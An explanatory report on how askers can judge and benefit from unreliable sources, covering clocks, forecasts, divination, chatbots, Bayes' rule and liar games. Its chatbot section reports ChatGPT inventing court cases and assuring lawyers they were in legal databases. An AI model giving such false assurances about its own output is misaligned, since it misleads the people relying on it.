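# Useful replies that are not true, and how an asker can judge an unreliable source

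## True, informative, reliable and useful: four different things

An unreliable source is a person, an instrument or a program that sometimes gives wrong answers. Examples include weather forecasters, doctors, fortune-tellers, old maps and chatbots. People who consult them often do better than they would have done alone, and navigators, meteorologists, philosophers and computer scientists have all studied how that can happen. In this report, the asker is the person with a question, the source is whoever or whatever answers it, and the reply is the answer.

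A watch that always runs ten minutes fast never shows the right time. It is still useful to an owner who knows the error, because they can subtract ten minutes and catch their train. A friend who borrows the watch without knowing it is fast leaves the platform at 2:55, when it shows 3:05, believing the three o'clock train has gone.

A reply is *true* if it matches the facts, which the watch's reading never does. *Reliability* is the share of a source's replies, on a stated kind of question, that are true. This watch's reliability on the exact time is zero, but if the owner only wants to know the hour, it is right for fifty minutes in every sixty. A reply is *informative* if it should change the probabilities the asker assigns to the possible answers. Because the owner knows the watch is ten minutes fast, a reading of 3:10 should make him certain that it is three o'clock. A reply is *useful*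 if it lets the asker do better than without it, after allowing for the time and effort of asking and checking. Only informativeness and usefulness depend on who is asking.

### Errors an asker can correct

Counting true replies can rank sources in the wrong order. In *The Two Clocks*, Lewis Carroll compared a stopped clock with one that loses a minute a day. The stopped clock is right twice a day, while the slow one is right only about once every two years, because it has to lose 720 minutes before it shows the correct time again. Carroll's imagined reader objects that the stopped clock is no use to someone who can't tell when it is right. Carroll gives the mock-helpful reply that if the clock stopped at eight, the reader can keep watching it, and it will be eight o'clock at the very moment the clock is right.

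The reader's protest is sound, and the computer scientist Susan Stepney explains why in *stopped clock is never right* (2012). Stepney treats a clock as a simple computer: someone sets it, it runs, and someone reads off the result by a rule. At a conference in Toulouse in 1999, Stepney wore a watch stuck on British time, an hour slow, and read it correctly all week by adding an hour. A watch that loses a minute every hour needs a more complicated rule. No rule works for a stopped clock on its own, because its display does not depend on the time, and any rule that gave the right answer would need a second clock. Stepney concludes that a stopped clock is never right, not even twice a day. That stretches the word "right", since the display does match the time twice a day, but nobody can learn the time from it, though a detective could learn when the clock stopped.

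A ship's chronometer keeps Greenwich time, and the navigator finds longitude from the difference between that and local time. In *Influence of chronometer error uncertainties on the Longitude of Shackleton's vessel, Endurance*, Bergman, Mearns and Stuart (2023) reconstructed the timekeeping of an expedition whose ship was stuck in the Antarctic ice in 1915. The crew rarely reset their chronometers, but they logged how far off each one was and how many seconds it gained or lost per day. On 2 November, the log lists the working watch as 40 minutes and 26 seconds slow. At that latitude, each second of error shifts a position by about 0.09 nautical miles, so a navigator who didn't use the log to correct the watch's time would have been off by more than 200 miles.

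A much smaller error made the expedition's recorded position wrong, because nobody knew about it. On 27 October, the day the crew abandoned ship, the log listed the chronometer in use as 2 minutes 38 seconds fast. Bergman and colleagues recalculated the error as roughly 3 minutes 7 seconds. The 29-second difference means the expedition was about two and a half miles east of its recorded position.

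An asker can correct for an error if it is regular. Hartnup, in an old paper on testing chronometers, advised mariners to choose one that keeps a steady rate in the temperatures they expect to meet, and described four that looked equally good although three were quite unfit to take to sea. Unlike the fast watch, most faulty sources do not err regularly. *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that random answers to true-or-false questions are right half the time, and that an asker cannot simply reverse the conclusions of bad reasoning to reach the truth.

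### Does information have to be true?

Some philosophers would object to calling a false reply informative at all. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, holds that false information is no more a kind of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) describes the dispute and gives a case that pulls the other way. Exactly 200 people will come to an event. One forecast is that 201 will come, which is false. Another is that between 100 and 200 will come, which is true. The caterer learns more from the false one. (Provided, one should add, that the caterer has reason to think forecasts of that sort come close.)

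Much of this disagreement is over the word "information", and the fast watch shows how little depends on it. By Dretske's definition, a signal carries the information that something is so if the probability that it is so is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 given the receiver's knowledge alone. The owner already knows that the watch is ten minutes fast. Given that knowledge and a reading of 3:10, the probability that it is three o'clock is 1. So, by Dretske's definition, the watch's false display carries true information to its owner. Dretske illustrates the role of the receiver's knowledge with a chess game. A player who learns that a knight is not on one square can work out which square it is on, if the player already knows that the knight's other possible squares are occupied.

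The definition is too strict in demanding certainty. Dretske imagines a bag with 94 red balls and 6 white ones, and denies that someone who knows the mixture has the information that a ball drawn from it is red. That may be right if the aim is to define knowledge, but knowing the mixture would still be very useful to anyone betting on the colour. An asker who deals with unreliable sources is nearly always in the bettor's position, so the test that matters here is the looser one of whether the probabilities should change.

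A source can be informative without making a statement. Fricker's *Group Testimony?* takes up the philosopher Edward Craig's distinction between a good informant, who tells people what they need to know, and a mere source of information, such as a barometer or a tree stump. A friend who comes home from a match with a sunburned nose is a source of information about the afternoon's weather without saying anything. The sunburn is neither true nor false, but it is informative to anyone who knows what sun does to skin.

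A reply can also be true but useless. Meteorologists distinguish a forecast's quality, meaning how well it matches what happened, from its value, meaning how much it helps someone make a decision. *Forecast verification*, a web guide maintained by meteorologists, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which has high quality but little value. In its example of the reverse, a computer model correctly predicts scattered thunderstorms in a region but puts them in the wrong spots. The forecast does poorly on standard scores, yet it may be just what a forecaster needs to warn the public.

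### Calibration and discrimination

Many sources attach a degree of confidence to their claims, and that confidence can be good or bad in two separate ways. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If a source is perfectly calibrated, 70% of the claims it gives 70% confidence are true. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right replies from wrong ones.

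Suppose it rains on 30% of days in some town, and a forecaster there announces a 30% chance of rain every morning. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't help a family choose a day for a picnic, because every day gets the same number. Now compare this forecaster with two rivals over 100 days, 30 of which turn out wet.

| Forecaster | Stated chance of rain | Days on which it rained |
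|---|---|---|
| A | 30% on all 100 days | 30 of 100 |
| B | 60% on 40 days, 10% on the other 60 | 24 of 40, and 6 of 60 |
| C | 90% on the same 40 days, 40% on the other 60 | 24 of 40, and 6 of 60 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B helps with the picnic, because a family that picks one of B's 10% days cuts its risk of rain from 30% to 10%. C is badly calibrated and overstates the chance of rain every time, but it sorts the days exactly as B does. A family that has kept a record of C's forecasts can correct them, as with the fast watch, by reading "90%" as 60% and "40%" as 10%, and do just as well as a family that uses B.

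That kind of repair cannot fix A. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert state the general rule that statistical correction can always, in principle, fix a forecaster's calibration but cannot improve its discrimination, which is its ability to tell different situations apart. (They call calibration "reliability", as meteorologists generally do, but it is unrelated to the share of replies that are true.) For the same reason, *Forecast verification* treats a standard measure of discrimination as a measure of *potential* usefulness. To use that potential to keep a picnic dry, an asker needs a record of past forecasts and what followed them.

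### Three ways to find out

The watch's owner had to learn that it was ten minutes fast. An asker can learn about such an error in three main ways, which differ in what the asker must already have.

A *check*, or verification, is a way for the asker to find out whether a particular reply is right without trusting the source. If a neighbour says the spare key is under the flowerpot, the asker can lift the flowerpot. A *known-answer test* is a question the asker puts to a source when they already know the answer or will soon learn it. For example, a cook who doubts a new thermometer can hold it in boiling water at sea level and see whether it reads 100°C. The result helps the cook judge how far to trust the thermometer later, inside a joint of meat. *Feedback* is learning whether a reply was right after relying on it, as when someone leaves their umbrella at home because a forecaster predicted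 a dry day, and then gets soaked.

Navigators routinely used known-answer tests. The crew of the *Endurance* rated their chronometers in Buenos Aires in October 1914, and the usual method was to take a sight of the sun from a place of known longitude. They had no such place out on the ice, so they timed the moon as it passed in front of stars and looked up in the 1915 Nautical Almanac when that should have happened. The almanac's predictions for the moon were slightly off, which caused the missing seconds. Bergman and colleagues show that the navigators did their sums correctly, so the error came from the answer they were checking against.

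### Chatbots

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. Given a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, explains how this process produces false statements. In the first and largest stage of training, the model learns from fluent text that isn't labelled true or false. It learns spelling and brackets well because they follow regular patterns, but birthdays don't, and a model that hasn't learned someone's birthday can still produce a date. Later training removes only some of these errors, because the usual tests give full marks for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". When the researchers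 asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who is one of them, it gave three different dates, all wrong. The model produces right and wrong dates by the same process and in the same assured tone, so the wording gives an asker little sign of which is which.

A chatbot could attach a degree of confidence to each reply, and then everything about forecasters A, B and C would apply to it. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a model that reports a confidence of 0.6 for every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. They argue that researchers have had more success with calibration than with discrimination. In the studies they reviewed, mostly of older models, a common score for discrimination,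 on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. Confidence at that level does help separate right answers from wrong ones, but many wrong answers still get high confidence. A model can also abstain from answering when its confidence is low, though it then withholds some answers that would have been right.

OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* warns users that ChatGPT can get dates and definitions wrong, invent quotations and refer to studies that do not exist. It also cautions that "Confidence isn't reliability". It recommends ChatGPT as a first draft and not a final source, and asks users to verify quotations, data and technical information, and to open the links when the program has searched the web. This advice is sensible, and more candid than the leaflet that comes with most products, but the page gives no error rates, either overall or for particular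 kinds of question. Users who have read it can be wary or check another source, but they can't correct for ChatGPT's errors because they don't know how large the errors are or in which direction they lean.

*The genealogical method in epistemology* (Kusch and McKenna, 2018) describes two tests in Craig's account of the good informant. The informant must be as likely to be right as the inquirer's needs require, and the inquirer must be able to tell that this is so. If the question is whether a tiger is coming, a person at the top of a tree passes both tests, the second because anyone can see who is up the tree. A chatbot may well pass the first test on many questions but fail the second, because its right and wrong replies look alike. The fast watch fails the first test but still serves its owner well. So a high rate of true replies is neither enough for an asker nor always necessary. What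 must an asker know, or be able to do, to gain from a source that is sometimes wrong?

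## Deciding whether the reply has to be true

An asker can sometimes tolerate a false reply, or one from a source that has no regard for the truth. They then don't have to find out how reliable the source is, but they still have to judge other things.

### Near enough

Someone with an appointment at 3:30 asks a stranger the time. The stranger's watch shows 3:08, and the stranger says "ten past three". The reply is false, but it does no harm, because the asker would also conclude from the exact time that there is no need to hurry.

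Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, investigated why people answer like this by asking strangers in Paris and Lille for the time. They did not look at the watches but inferred rounding from the replies. A fifth of all times fall on a multiple of five minutes, so if more than 20% of replies did, some people must have been rounding. They estimated the percentage of people who round by subtracting 20 from the percentage of such replies and dividing the result by 0.8.

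At a science campus in Paris, 97% of students whose watches had hands rounded the time, and so did 57% of those with digital watches. It takes less effort to read out a digital display than to round it, so laziness can't explain the 57%, though habit might, or doubt about whether the watch was right. The other two experiments, in which everyone had a watch with hands, make those explanations less likely to be the whole story. In a shopping centre in Lille, 94% rounded when the experimenter simply asked the time, but only 49% did when he held up a watch and said it was going wrong. In the Luxembourg Gardens, the experimenters mentioned an appointment. When it was more than a quarter of an hour away, 97% of people rounded, and when it was closer, 75% did. Habit and doubt would presumably have been the same in both groups, so people seem to adjust their precision to what the asker is likely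 to need. (The last comparison rests on only 99 replies.)

The figures are less reassuring for someone setting a watch. About 60% of the replies in that group were multiples of five, when only about 20% of the true readings would have been. So if such an asker hears "ten past three", there is about a two in three chance that the time has been rounded. "Eight minutes past" is safer, because nobody rounds to eight. An asker who needs the exact minute has to realise that the reply may be rounded and ask again.

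Wilson and Sperber's *Truthfulness and Relevance* (2002) builds a theory of conversation on cases like these. The philosophers Paul Grice and David Lewis had held that a rule or convention of truthfulness governs what speakers say. Wilson and Sperber argue that hearers instead expect relevance, meaning that a remark will lead them to conclusions that matter to them without much effort. In one example, Mary and Peter, who are both unfit, are planning a cycling holiday, and Mary says that Holland is flat. This is strictly false, since Holland has a few hills, but Peter correctly concludes that the cycling will be easy. It does not occur to him to conclude that there are no hills at all.

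Lewis could answer that Mary's remark is true enough by the loose standards of precision that apply to a chat about holidays. Wilson and Sperber reply with the example of a lecture announced for five o'clock. The audience won't mind if it starts at 5:05, but they will if it starts at 4:55 and they miss the beginning. They would also rather it finished early than late. A looser standard of precision should allow errors in both directions equally, so it doesn't explain these preferences. Lewis's defenders could add separate standards for beginnings and endings, but they would have to work out what the audience cares about to set them, so their explanation would depend on relevance.

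Whichever theory is right, the conclusions an asker draws from a reply have to be true, even if the reply is not. "Five o'clock" is good enough for a student deciding when to leave the library, but not for a radio technician about to broadcast the lecture live. Van der Henst and colleagues agree with Dretske that genuine information is true, but they look for it in the hearer's conclusions rather than in the words of the sentence.

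Scientists use falsehoods of this kind deliberately. The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, treats molecules as points that take up no room and do not attract one another, which is not true of any real gas. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such assumptions "felicitous falsehoods", and argues that they can aid understanding because they bring out a feature that the model shares with what it represents. The law works well for the air in a bicycle tyre, but it cannot explain how a refrigerator works, because that depends on vapour condensing into liquid and an ideal gas never condenses. A physicist knows which conclusions to avoid, but a student who has just copied down the formula may not. The stranger in the park could adjust the reply after hearing about the appointment, whereas a textbook author has to rely on readers to work out whether the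 formula suits their purpose.

### Unpredictable on purpose

In 1957 the anthropologist Omar Khayyam Moore argued that hunters could benefit from replies that had no connection with the truth. The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit quotes the argument at length in *Randomized Algorithms in "Primitive" Cultures*. The Naskapi, a people of Labrador and northern Quebec, lived on caribou, fish and small game. To decide where to hunt, they heated an animal's shoulder blade until it cracked and scorched, then read the marks. Moore reasoned that animals grow wary of places where people hunt too often, and that hunters with regular habits are easy to avoid. People also find it hard to behave irregularly, even when they try. The cracks in a bone have nothing to do with where the last hunt went well, so hunters who followed them would have become less predictable.

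Suppose a herd spends each day in one of two valleys, and the hunters have time to search only one. If the hunters alternate between the valleys and the herd comes to respond to the pattern, they will never find it. If they toss a coin each morning, they will find the herd on about half the days, however wary it is. The toss is useful even though its result gives the hunters no information about where the herd is. It stops being useful once they have better evidence, such as fresh tracks in one valley, and they should then search that valley.

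Besides this arithmetic, Moore's account of the Naskapi depends on the assumption that hunters and animals respond to one another, which Moore introduced with the words "if it may be assumed". In 1983 Vollweiler and Sanchez rejected the whole account. They argued that hunters did not randomise their behaviour, that caribou numbers did not rise and fall with human hunting, and that people who practise divination steer the results towards their own choices, whether or not they mean to. The point about numbers is the weakest, since a herd could learn to avoid hunters without growing or shrinking.

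Steering is a much more serious problem for Moore, because a hunter who chooses how to read the bone is no longer choosing at random. Shallit also quotes the ethnographer Frank Speck, who described how practitioners used ingenuity and imagination to see rivers, lakes, trails and animals in the burnt marks. A hunter who already favours a certain lake may well see it in the marks. The Lake St. John Montagnais, a neighbouring people Speck also studied, consulted oracles about the weather, illness and personal matters as well as hunting, according to *shoulder blade*, the Field Museum's catalogue entry for a bone of this kind. Unpredictability is no help with the weather, which does not move to avoid people as game does. Divination might still have helped the hunters by accident, but unpredictability is unlikely to be why they practised it.

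Some retellings leave out Moore's "if". Barrett and Doughty (1999), in *Magic, Innovation and Decision Making*, present it as an established finding that the ritual saved communities when game was scarce, and suggest that magic might help with pollution, poverty and war. They also change the explanation, saying that hunters kept going back to places where the game had run out, and that following the bone took them somewhere new. That could work even if caribou took no notice of hunters' habits, but any new place would do, and hunters who knew the country could probably choose a better one than they would find by reading cracks in a bone. The story reached a wider public through the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, as Nautilus' *The Secret of Our Evolutionary Success Is Faith* recounts.

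Henrich later helped to show that people who consult diviners usually want the truth. Hong and Henrich (2021), in *The Cultural Evolution of Epistemic Practices*, describe how the Yi of southwestern China choose an animal to sacrifice when someone is ill. One diviner drops an egg yolk into water and picks an animal by reading the bubbles. A doubtful client can go to another diviner, who burns a sheep's shoulder blade and reads the cracks to see whether the sacrifice will work. Someone who only wanted to be unpredictable would have no reason to seek a second opinion. When Hong and Henrich asked 47 Yi adults how often divination or magic works, the average answer was 64% of the time. A random answer has no hidden advantage when someone is ill. Hong and Henrich report that people who try traditional healing first often reach a doctor late, for example after appendicitis has become acute.

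Random choices can also settle arguments. Hong, in *Divination*, surveys theories that divination relieves anxiety or resolves disputes. In one, a family choosing where to build a house may end up moving away from relatives, which looks less like a personal slight if a diviner picks the site. Hong argues that explanations like this depend on people believing that divination reveals something. That is probably right about diviners, but a random choice can settle a dispute without any such belief. Two cricket captains accept a coin toss although neither thinks it shows which side deserves to bat first. They only need to be sure that nobody can control how the coin lands. Anyone using a random choice needs the same assurance, and should also make sure they are not ignoring better evidence.

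### Stories, drafts and ideas

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined "bullshit" as speech produced without concern for whether it is true. It differs from lying because a liar has to keep the truth in mind to avoid it. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus argues that a chatbot can produce only bullshit, because it has a model of how people talk but not of the world they are talking about.

There is some evidence against this. Researchers trained a small language model only on records of Othello games and found a representation of the board inside it. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text mixes such games with everything else people write, including essays on Shakespeare's *Othello*, and that the other material can cause errors. That may explain why a chatbot would play badly, but it doesn't show that the chatbot has no model of the board. In any case, Frankfurt's word describes how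 someone produces a statement, and a statement made without concern for the truth may still be true.

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called it a bullshit generator, but they listed three kinds of task for which it could still be very useful. One was work that users can easily check, such as finding mistakes in computer code. Another was fiction and entertainment, where they thought truth was irrelevant. The third was translation, which they expected chatbots to do well because the training text contains pages that exist in several languages, and these can act as a source of truth. Mistakes in a translation can still matter. A traveller who shows a waiter a translated sentence about a nut allergy needs it to be right. Facts can matter in fiction as well. A novelist describing a medieval English kitchen may want to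 know whether the cook could have had potatoes.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought it "far from obvious" that people would soon use chatbots in everyday life, whether for learning, for company or in place of a search engine. They were wrong. Less than three years later, in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor had reasoned that even a 10% failure rate is too high for many purposes, and that few uses could do without a dependable source of truth. Chatbots have since become far more capable, and people have found many uses in which an occasional mistake does little harm. The number of users does not show how much each of these changes contributed. It also does not show how much users gain, since people can overrate an unreliable source, as most of the Yi adults did in thinking that divination usually worked.

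Magnus objects to the common suggestion of using a chatbot to brainstorm or write a first draft and then correcting the result, because writers editing their own rough drafts know which parts report facts and which are guesses. A chatbot's draft does not mark the difference, so the editor must still either believe each claim or check it.

This objection is strong when the draft is full of facts that the asker doesn't already know. Magnus discusses a proposal by a group of bioethicists that chatbots could write the background sections of academic papers, where the work is more or less routine. But a survey of earlier research has to cite publications that exist and describe them correctly, and looking up every one may take as long as writing the survey. In 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether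 the cases were real, and it had replied that they were in legal databases, which it could not consult.

The objection is much weaker when the asker supplies the facts. A tenant who wants a polite letter to the landlord about a leaking tap already knows which tap leaks and when it started, and can quickly check whether the letter gets both right.

Magnus treats brainstorming the same way as drafting, but an idea is not a claim the asker has to believe. Suppose the owner of a new café asks for twenty possible names and nineteen are bad. Reading them takes a minute, and the owner ends up with one good name. If the owner instead asks for twenty facts about hygiene law and nineteen are correct, the one error could get the café closed. The list of names is more useful, although nearly everything on it is bad, because the owner can recognise a bad name but not a false statement about the law.

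Sometimes a false statement is just as easy to reject. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that two of those names must be wrong without knowing what the thesis is.

Bad replies are not always so easy to discard. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how users of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, began posting answers written with ChatGPT. Thousands were wrong but looked right, so experts had to examine them before anyone could remove them. The site banned such answers within a week. Ideas can also depend on facts the asker does not have. A cook who asks for supper ideas can ignore ten dull ones, but should not try one that calls for wild mushrooms unless they can tell which are poisonous. Even the café's owner, after finding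 a name they like, has to check whether another café is using it.

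## Working out what an unreliable reply is worth

Many questions do need an answer that is true, or at least probably true. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella wants to know if it will rain, and a forecaster who is sometimes wrong can still help. If that person knows how often the forecaster is wrong, they can calculate how much the forecast helps.

### Yes-or-no questions

Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, whichever answer is right. The asker can use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. It is simplest with odds, meaning the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. The asker multiplies the odds by p/(1 − p) if the source replies "yes" and divides them by it if the source replies "no".

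A "yes" from a source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of yes by 0.8/0.2, or 4. An asker who started at even odds should move to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An asker who started at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to 4 to 9, about 31%. So "no" can still be the more likely answer after a fairly reliable source says "yes".

If a source is right only 20% of the time, its "yes" divides the odds by 4, just as a "no" would from a source that is right 80% of the time. An asker who knows this can reverse every reply and do just as well as with the better source, much as someone who knows how fast the watch is can still work out the time.

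Suppose the asker knows that the source is one of these two kinds, but has no idea which. Its first reply has a 50% chance of being right, the average of 80% and 20%, so the asker multiplies the odds by 1 and learns nothing about the question. The asker could find out which kind of source it is by asking a few questions with known answers, and its other replies would then become informative.

Information theory measures how informative a reply is in bits. A perfectly reliable yes-or-no reply gives the asker one bit if yes and no were equally likely beforehand. If the source is instead right with probability p, the reply gives 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains after the reply.

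An asker can also use bits to estimate roughly how many questions they will need. *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002) reports a result by Alfréd Rényi about finding one object among M when each answer has the same independent chance p of being wrong. For large M, the asker needs about log₂ M divided by 1 − H(p) questions. The last column below gives this number for a million objects.

| How often the source is right | Bits per reply | Questions to find one object in a million |
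|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 20 |
| 90% | 0.53 | about 38 |
| 80% or 20% | 0.28 | about 72 |
| 60% | 0.03 | about 690 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

A fall in reliability from 90% to 80% nearly halves the information in each reply. An asker who wants to be very sure of the result needs somewhat more questions than the formula gives.

### Informative but not useful

A reply can carry information and still not be worth having. Suppose someone is leaving home when the probability of rain is 0.3. They rate getting soaked as 10 units of bother and carrying an umbrella as 2. With no forecast, leaving the umbrella behind means 3 units of bother on average (0.3 × 10), so they should carry it. In general, they should carry it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.2.

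Of 100 such days, 30 will be wet and 70 dry. A forecaster who is right 80% of the time will predict rain on 24 of the wet days and, wrongly, on 14 of the dry ones. Someone who follows these forecasts carries an umbrella on 38 days, at a cost of 76. They leave it at home on the other 62 days and get soaked on 6 of them, at a cost of 60. The total is 136, or 1.36 a day, so the forecasts save them 0.64 a day. If a forecast cost more than that, they would do better without it.

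A forecaster who is right 60% of the time will predict a dry day on 54 of the 100 days, and 12 of those will be wet. That is a 22% chance of rain, still above 20%, so the walker should carry the umbrella when the forecast is dry as well as when it is for rain. The forecasts are informative, since they move the probability of rain from 30% to either 22% or 39%, but they are worth nothing to this walker because they never change the decision. Someone who followed them anyway would lose 2.12 a day, more than with no forecaster. At these costs, forecasts are useful only when the forecaster is right more than about 63% of the time.

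Other people would value the same forecasts differently. A neighbour in an old coat, who would lose only 8 if soaked, should leave the umbrella at home when the 60% forecaster predicts a dry day. This would save the neighbour 0.12 a day. A violinist who would lose 40 should ignore even the 80% forecaster, because nearly 10% of the days forecast as dry turn out wet.

The direction of the errors also matters. A forecaster who predicts rain on all 30 wet days and on 35 of the dry ones is right on only 65 days in 100. But someone who follows these forecasts never gets wet and spends 1.30 a day on carrying umbrellas, slightly less than with the forecaster who is right on 80. Even the violinist can rely on this forecaster's dry forecasts. A single figure for reliability is therefore not enough, because the asker needs to know both how often the source misses rain and how often it gives a false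 alarm.

### Twenty questions with a liar

An asker who can ask several questions can make up for wrong answers by choosing the questions well. In his memoirs, published in 1976, the mathematician Stanisław Ulam described a game of twenty questions in which the person answering may lie. Rényi had proposed a similar game in 1961, in which wrong answers arise because the other player "misunderstands the question or does not know certain facts". In Ulam's game, one player thinks of a number between one and a million. If every answer is true, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough, because each can halve the number of candidates and 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. How many are needed if one answer may be false?

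The best method never needs more than 25 questions. The obvious method, which is to ask every question twice and a third time if the answers differ, can take 41.

Counting the possible answers shows that 24 questions are too few. Suppose there are n possible numbers and q questions. Each number can produce q + 1 different strings of answers, because either all the answers are true or one of the q answers is a lie. Two different numbers must never produce the same string, or the questioner could not tell them apart. There are only 2^q possible strings, so n(q + 1) can be at most 2^q. With a million numbers and 24 questions, n(q + 1) is 25 million but 2^q is only about 16.8 million, so the task is impossible. With 25 questions, the figures are 26 million and about 33.6 million, so this argument does not rule out 25.

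*A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a method that succeeds in 25 questions. The questioner writes the numbers in binary, which takes 20 digits, and asks about each digit in turn. This leaves 21 candidates, of which one fits all 20 answers and the other 20 each fit all but one.

Five questions remain. The questioner asks whether the number is in a group consisting of the favourite and 11 of the others. If the answer is "no", either the number is the favourite and this answer was the lie, or it is one of the nine others outside the group and the lie came earlier. In both cases the lie has been used, so the remaining four answers must be true, which is more than enough to identify one of ten candidates. If the answer is "yes", the nine outside the group are ruled out, because each of them would require a second lie. The questioner then does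 the same with the favourite and four of the remaining 11, and so on.

Allowing for more lies takes only a few more questions. Pelc gives 29 questions for up to two lies and 33 for up to three, and from nine lies onwards each further lie adds three questions. The questioner doesn't need to know which answers are false, but does need a limit on how many can be, because someone who allows for one lie and gets two may end up certain of the wrong number.

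When up to a third of all the answers may be lies and there are at least five candidates, no number of questions guarantees success. If the errors are random, the questioner can become as confident as they like by asking more questions, even when 40% of the answers are wrong. A liar who chooses when to lie is therefore much harder to deal with than a source that makes honest mistakes just as often.

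A source that makes honest mistakes may give the same wrong answer every time, as a piece of testing equipment with a permanent fault would, so asking again doesn't help. Pelc shows that when there are more than three candidates and at most one answer is wrong, a ban on repeating questions doesn't increase the number needed. Instead of repeating a question, the questioner can ask about different but overlapping groups.

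*Rényi-Ulam Games and Online Computation with Imperfect Advice* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2023) applies the same mathematics to decisions such as selling a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner must accept or refuse each on the spot, knowing only that every offer will be between £100,000 and £400,000. An owner who takes the first offer of at least £200,000, or the last offer if none is that high, is sure to get at least half the highest offer.

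Suppose the owner asks an adviser ten yes-or-no questions about the coming offers and uses the replies to decide which price to hold out for. If at most one reply is wrong, the owner is guaranteed about 97% of the best price. The guarantee falls to 63% with up to three wrong replies, and to 50% with up to five, the same as without asking.

### Getting the truth from a liar

A traveller at a fork in the road meets a local who either always tells the truth or always lies. Asking "Does the left road go to the town?" is useless, because the reply is as likely to be false as true. The traveller should instead ask, "If I asked you whether the left road goes to the town, would you say yes?" If the road does go there, a truthful local would say yes to the plain question, and so says yes to this one. A liar would say no to the plain question, but lies about that and also says yes. The two lies cancel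 out, so the traveller gets one bit of information, while the plain question would have given none.

The philosopher George Boolos built on this trick in a puzzle he published in 1996 as the hardest logic puzzle ever. Three gods, A, B and C, are called True, False and Random, in an unknown order. True always tells the truth, False always lies, and Random answers at random. They understand English but reply "da" or "ja". One of these words means yes and the other means no, but the solver doesn't know which. The task is to identify all three gods with three yes-or-no questions. Two questions would not be enough, because there are six possible orders and two replies could distinguish only four.

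Brian and Landon Rabern simplified the solution in 2008 with questions of the form "If I asked you whether X is so, would you say ja?" If True or False answers "ja", X is always so. If "ja" means no, that reverses both the imagined reply and the real one, and the two reversals cancel out, as the lies do.

The solver first asks B, in this form, whether A is Random. If B replies "ja", then either A is Random, or B is Random and the reply is meaningless. Either way, C is not Random. If B replies "da", the same reasoning shows that A is not Random. The solver then asks the god who is certainly not Random, "If I asked you whether you are False, would you say ja?" Finally, the solver asks the same god whether B is Random, and the reply identifies the other two. The first step is clever because its conclusion holds even if B's reply was worthless.

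The solver has to know a great deal about the errors, including that exactly one god answers at random and the other two are always consistent. Boolos also said that a coin decides whether Random speaks truly or falsely. Taken literally, this makes the puzzle easier than he intended, because a god who lied consistently throughout a reply would answer the roundabout question correctly. The Raberns therefore proposed that the coin should decide which word Random says.

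The trick also depends on False lying about everything, including what False would say, so it doesn't work on most of the unreliable sources that people actually consult. A local who has misremembered the way to the town would give the same wrong reply to the roundabout question as to the plain one.

### Advice of unknown quality

Often an asker knows neither a source's error rate nor a limit on the number of lies it will tell. Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019), in *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, give the example of a banker who tells a customer to put a whole account into one company's shares. Following the advice could be wonderful or catastrophic, and a prudent customer would look for something in between.

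Computer scientists study such compromises under the name "algorithms with predictions". They divide what the asker spends by the least anyone could have spent with hindsight, so a lower ratio is better. A method's *consistency* is its highest ratio when the prediction is right, and its *robustness* is its highest ratio over all predictions, however wrong.

The standard example is a skier who can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for 10, and does not know how many days the skiing will last. A skier who knew would buy at once if it were going to last ten days or more, and rent otherwise. A skier who ignores predictions can rent for nine days and buy on the tenth. At worst, this skier pays 19 when 10 would have been enough, a ratio of 1.9, and no fixed rule without a prediction can guarantee a lower ratio.

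A skier who fully trusts a prediction buys on the first day if it is for ten days or more, and otherwise never buys. This is perfect when the prediction is right, but the loss has no limit when it is wrong. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, propose a compromise set by a number λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. The skier waits until day 10λ to buy after a long prediction, and until day 10/λ after a short one. With λ = 0.5, those are days 5 and 20. The ratio is then at most 1 + λ, or 1.5, if the prediction is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ, or 3, if it is wrong.

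| Predicted days | Actual days | Lowest possible cost | Ignoring the prediction | Trusting it completely | Compromise (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 30 | 10 | 19 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 or more | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| 10 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Fewer than 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
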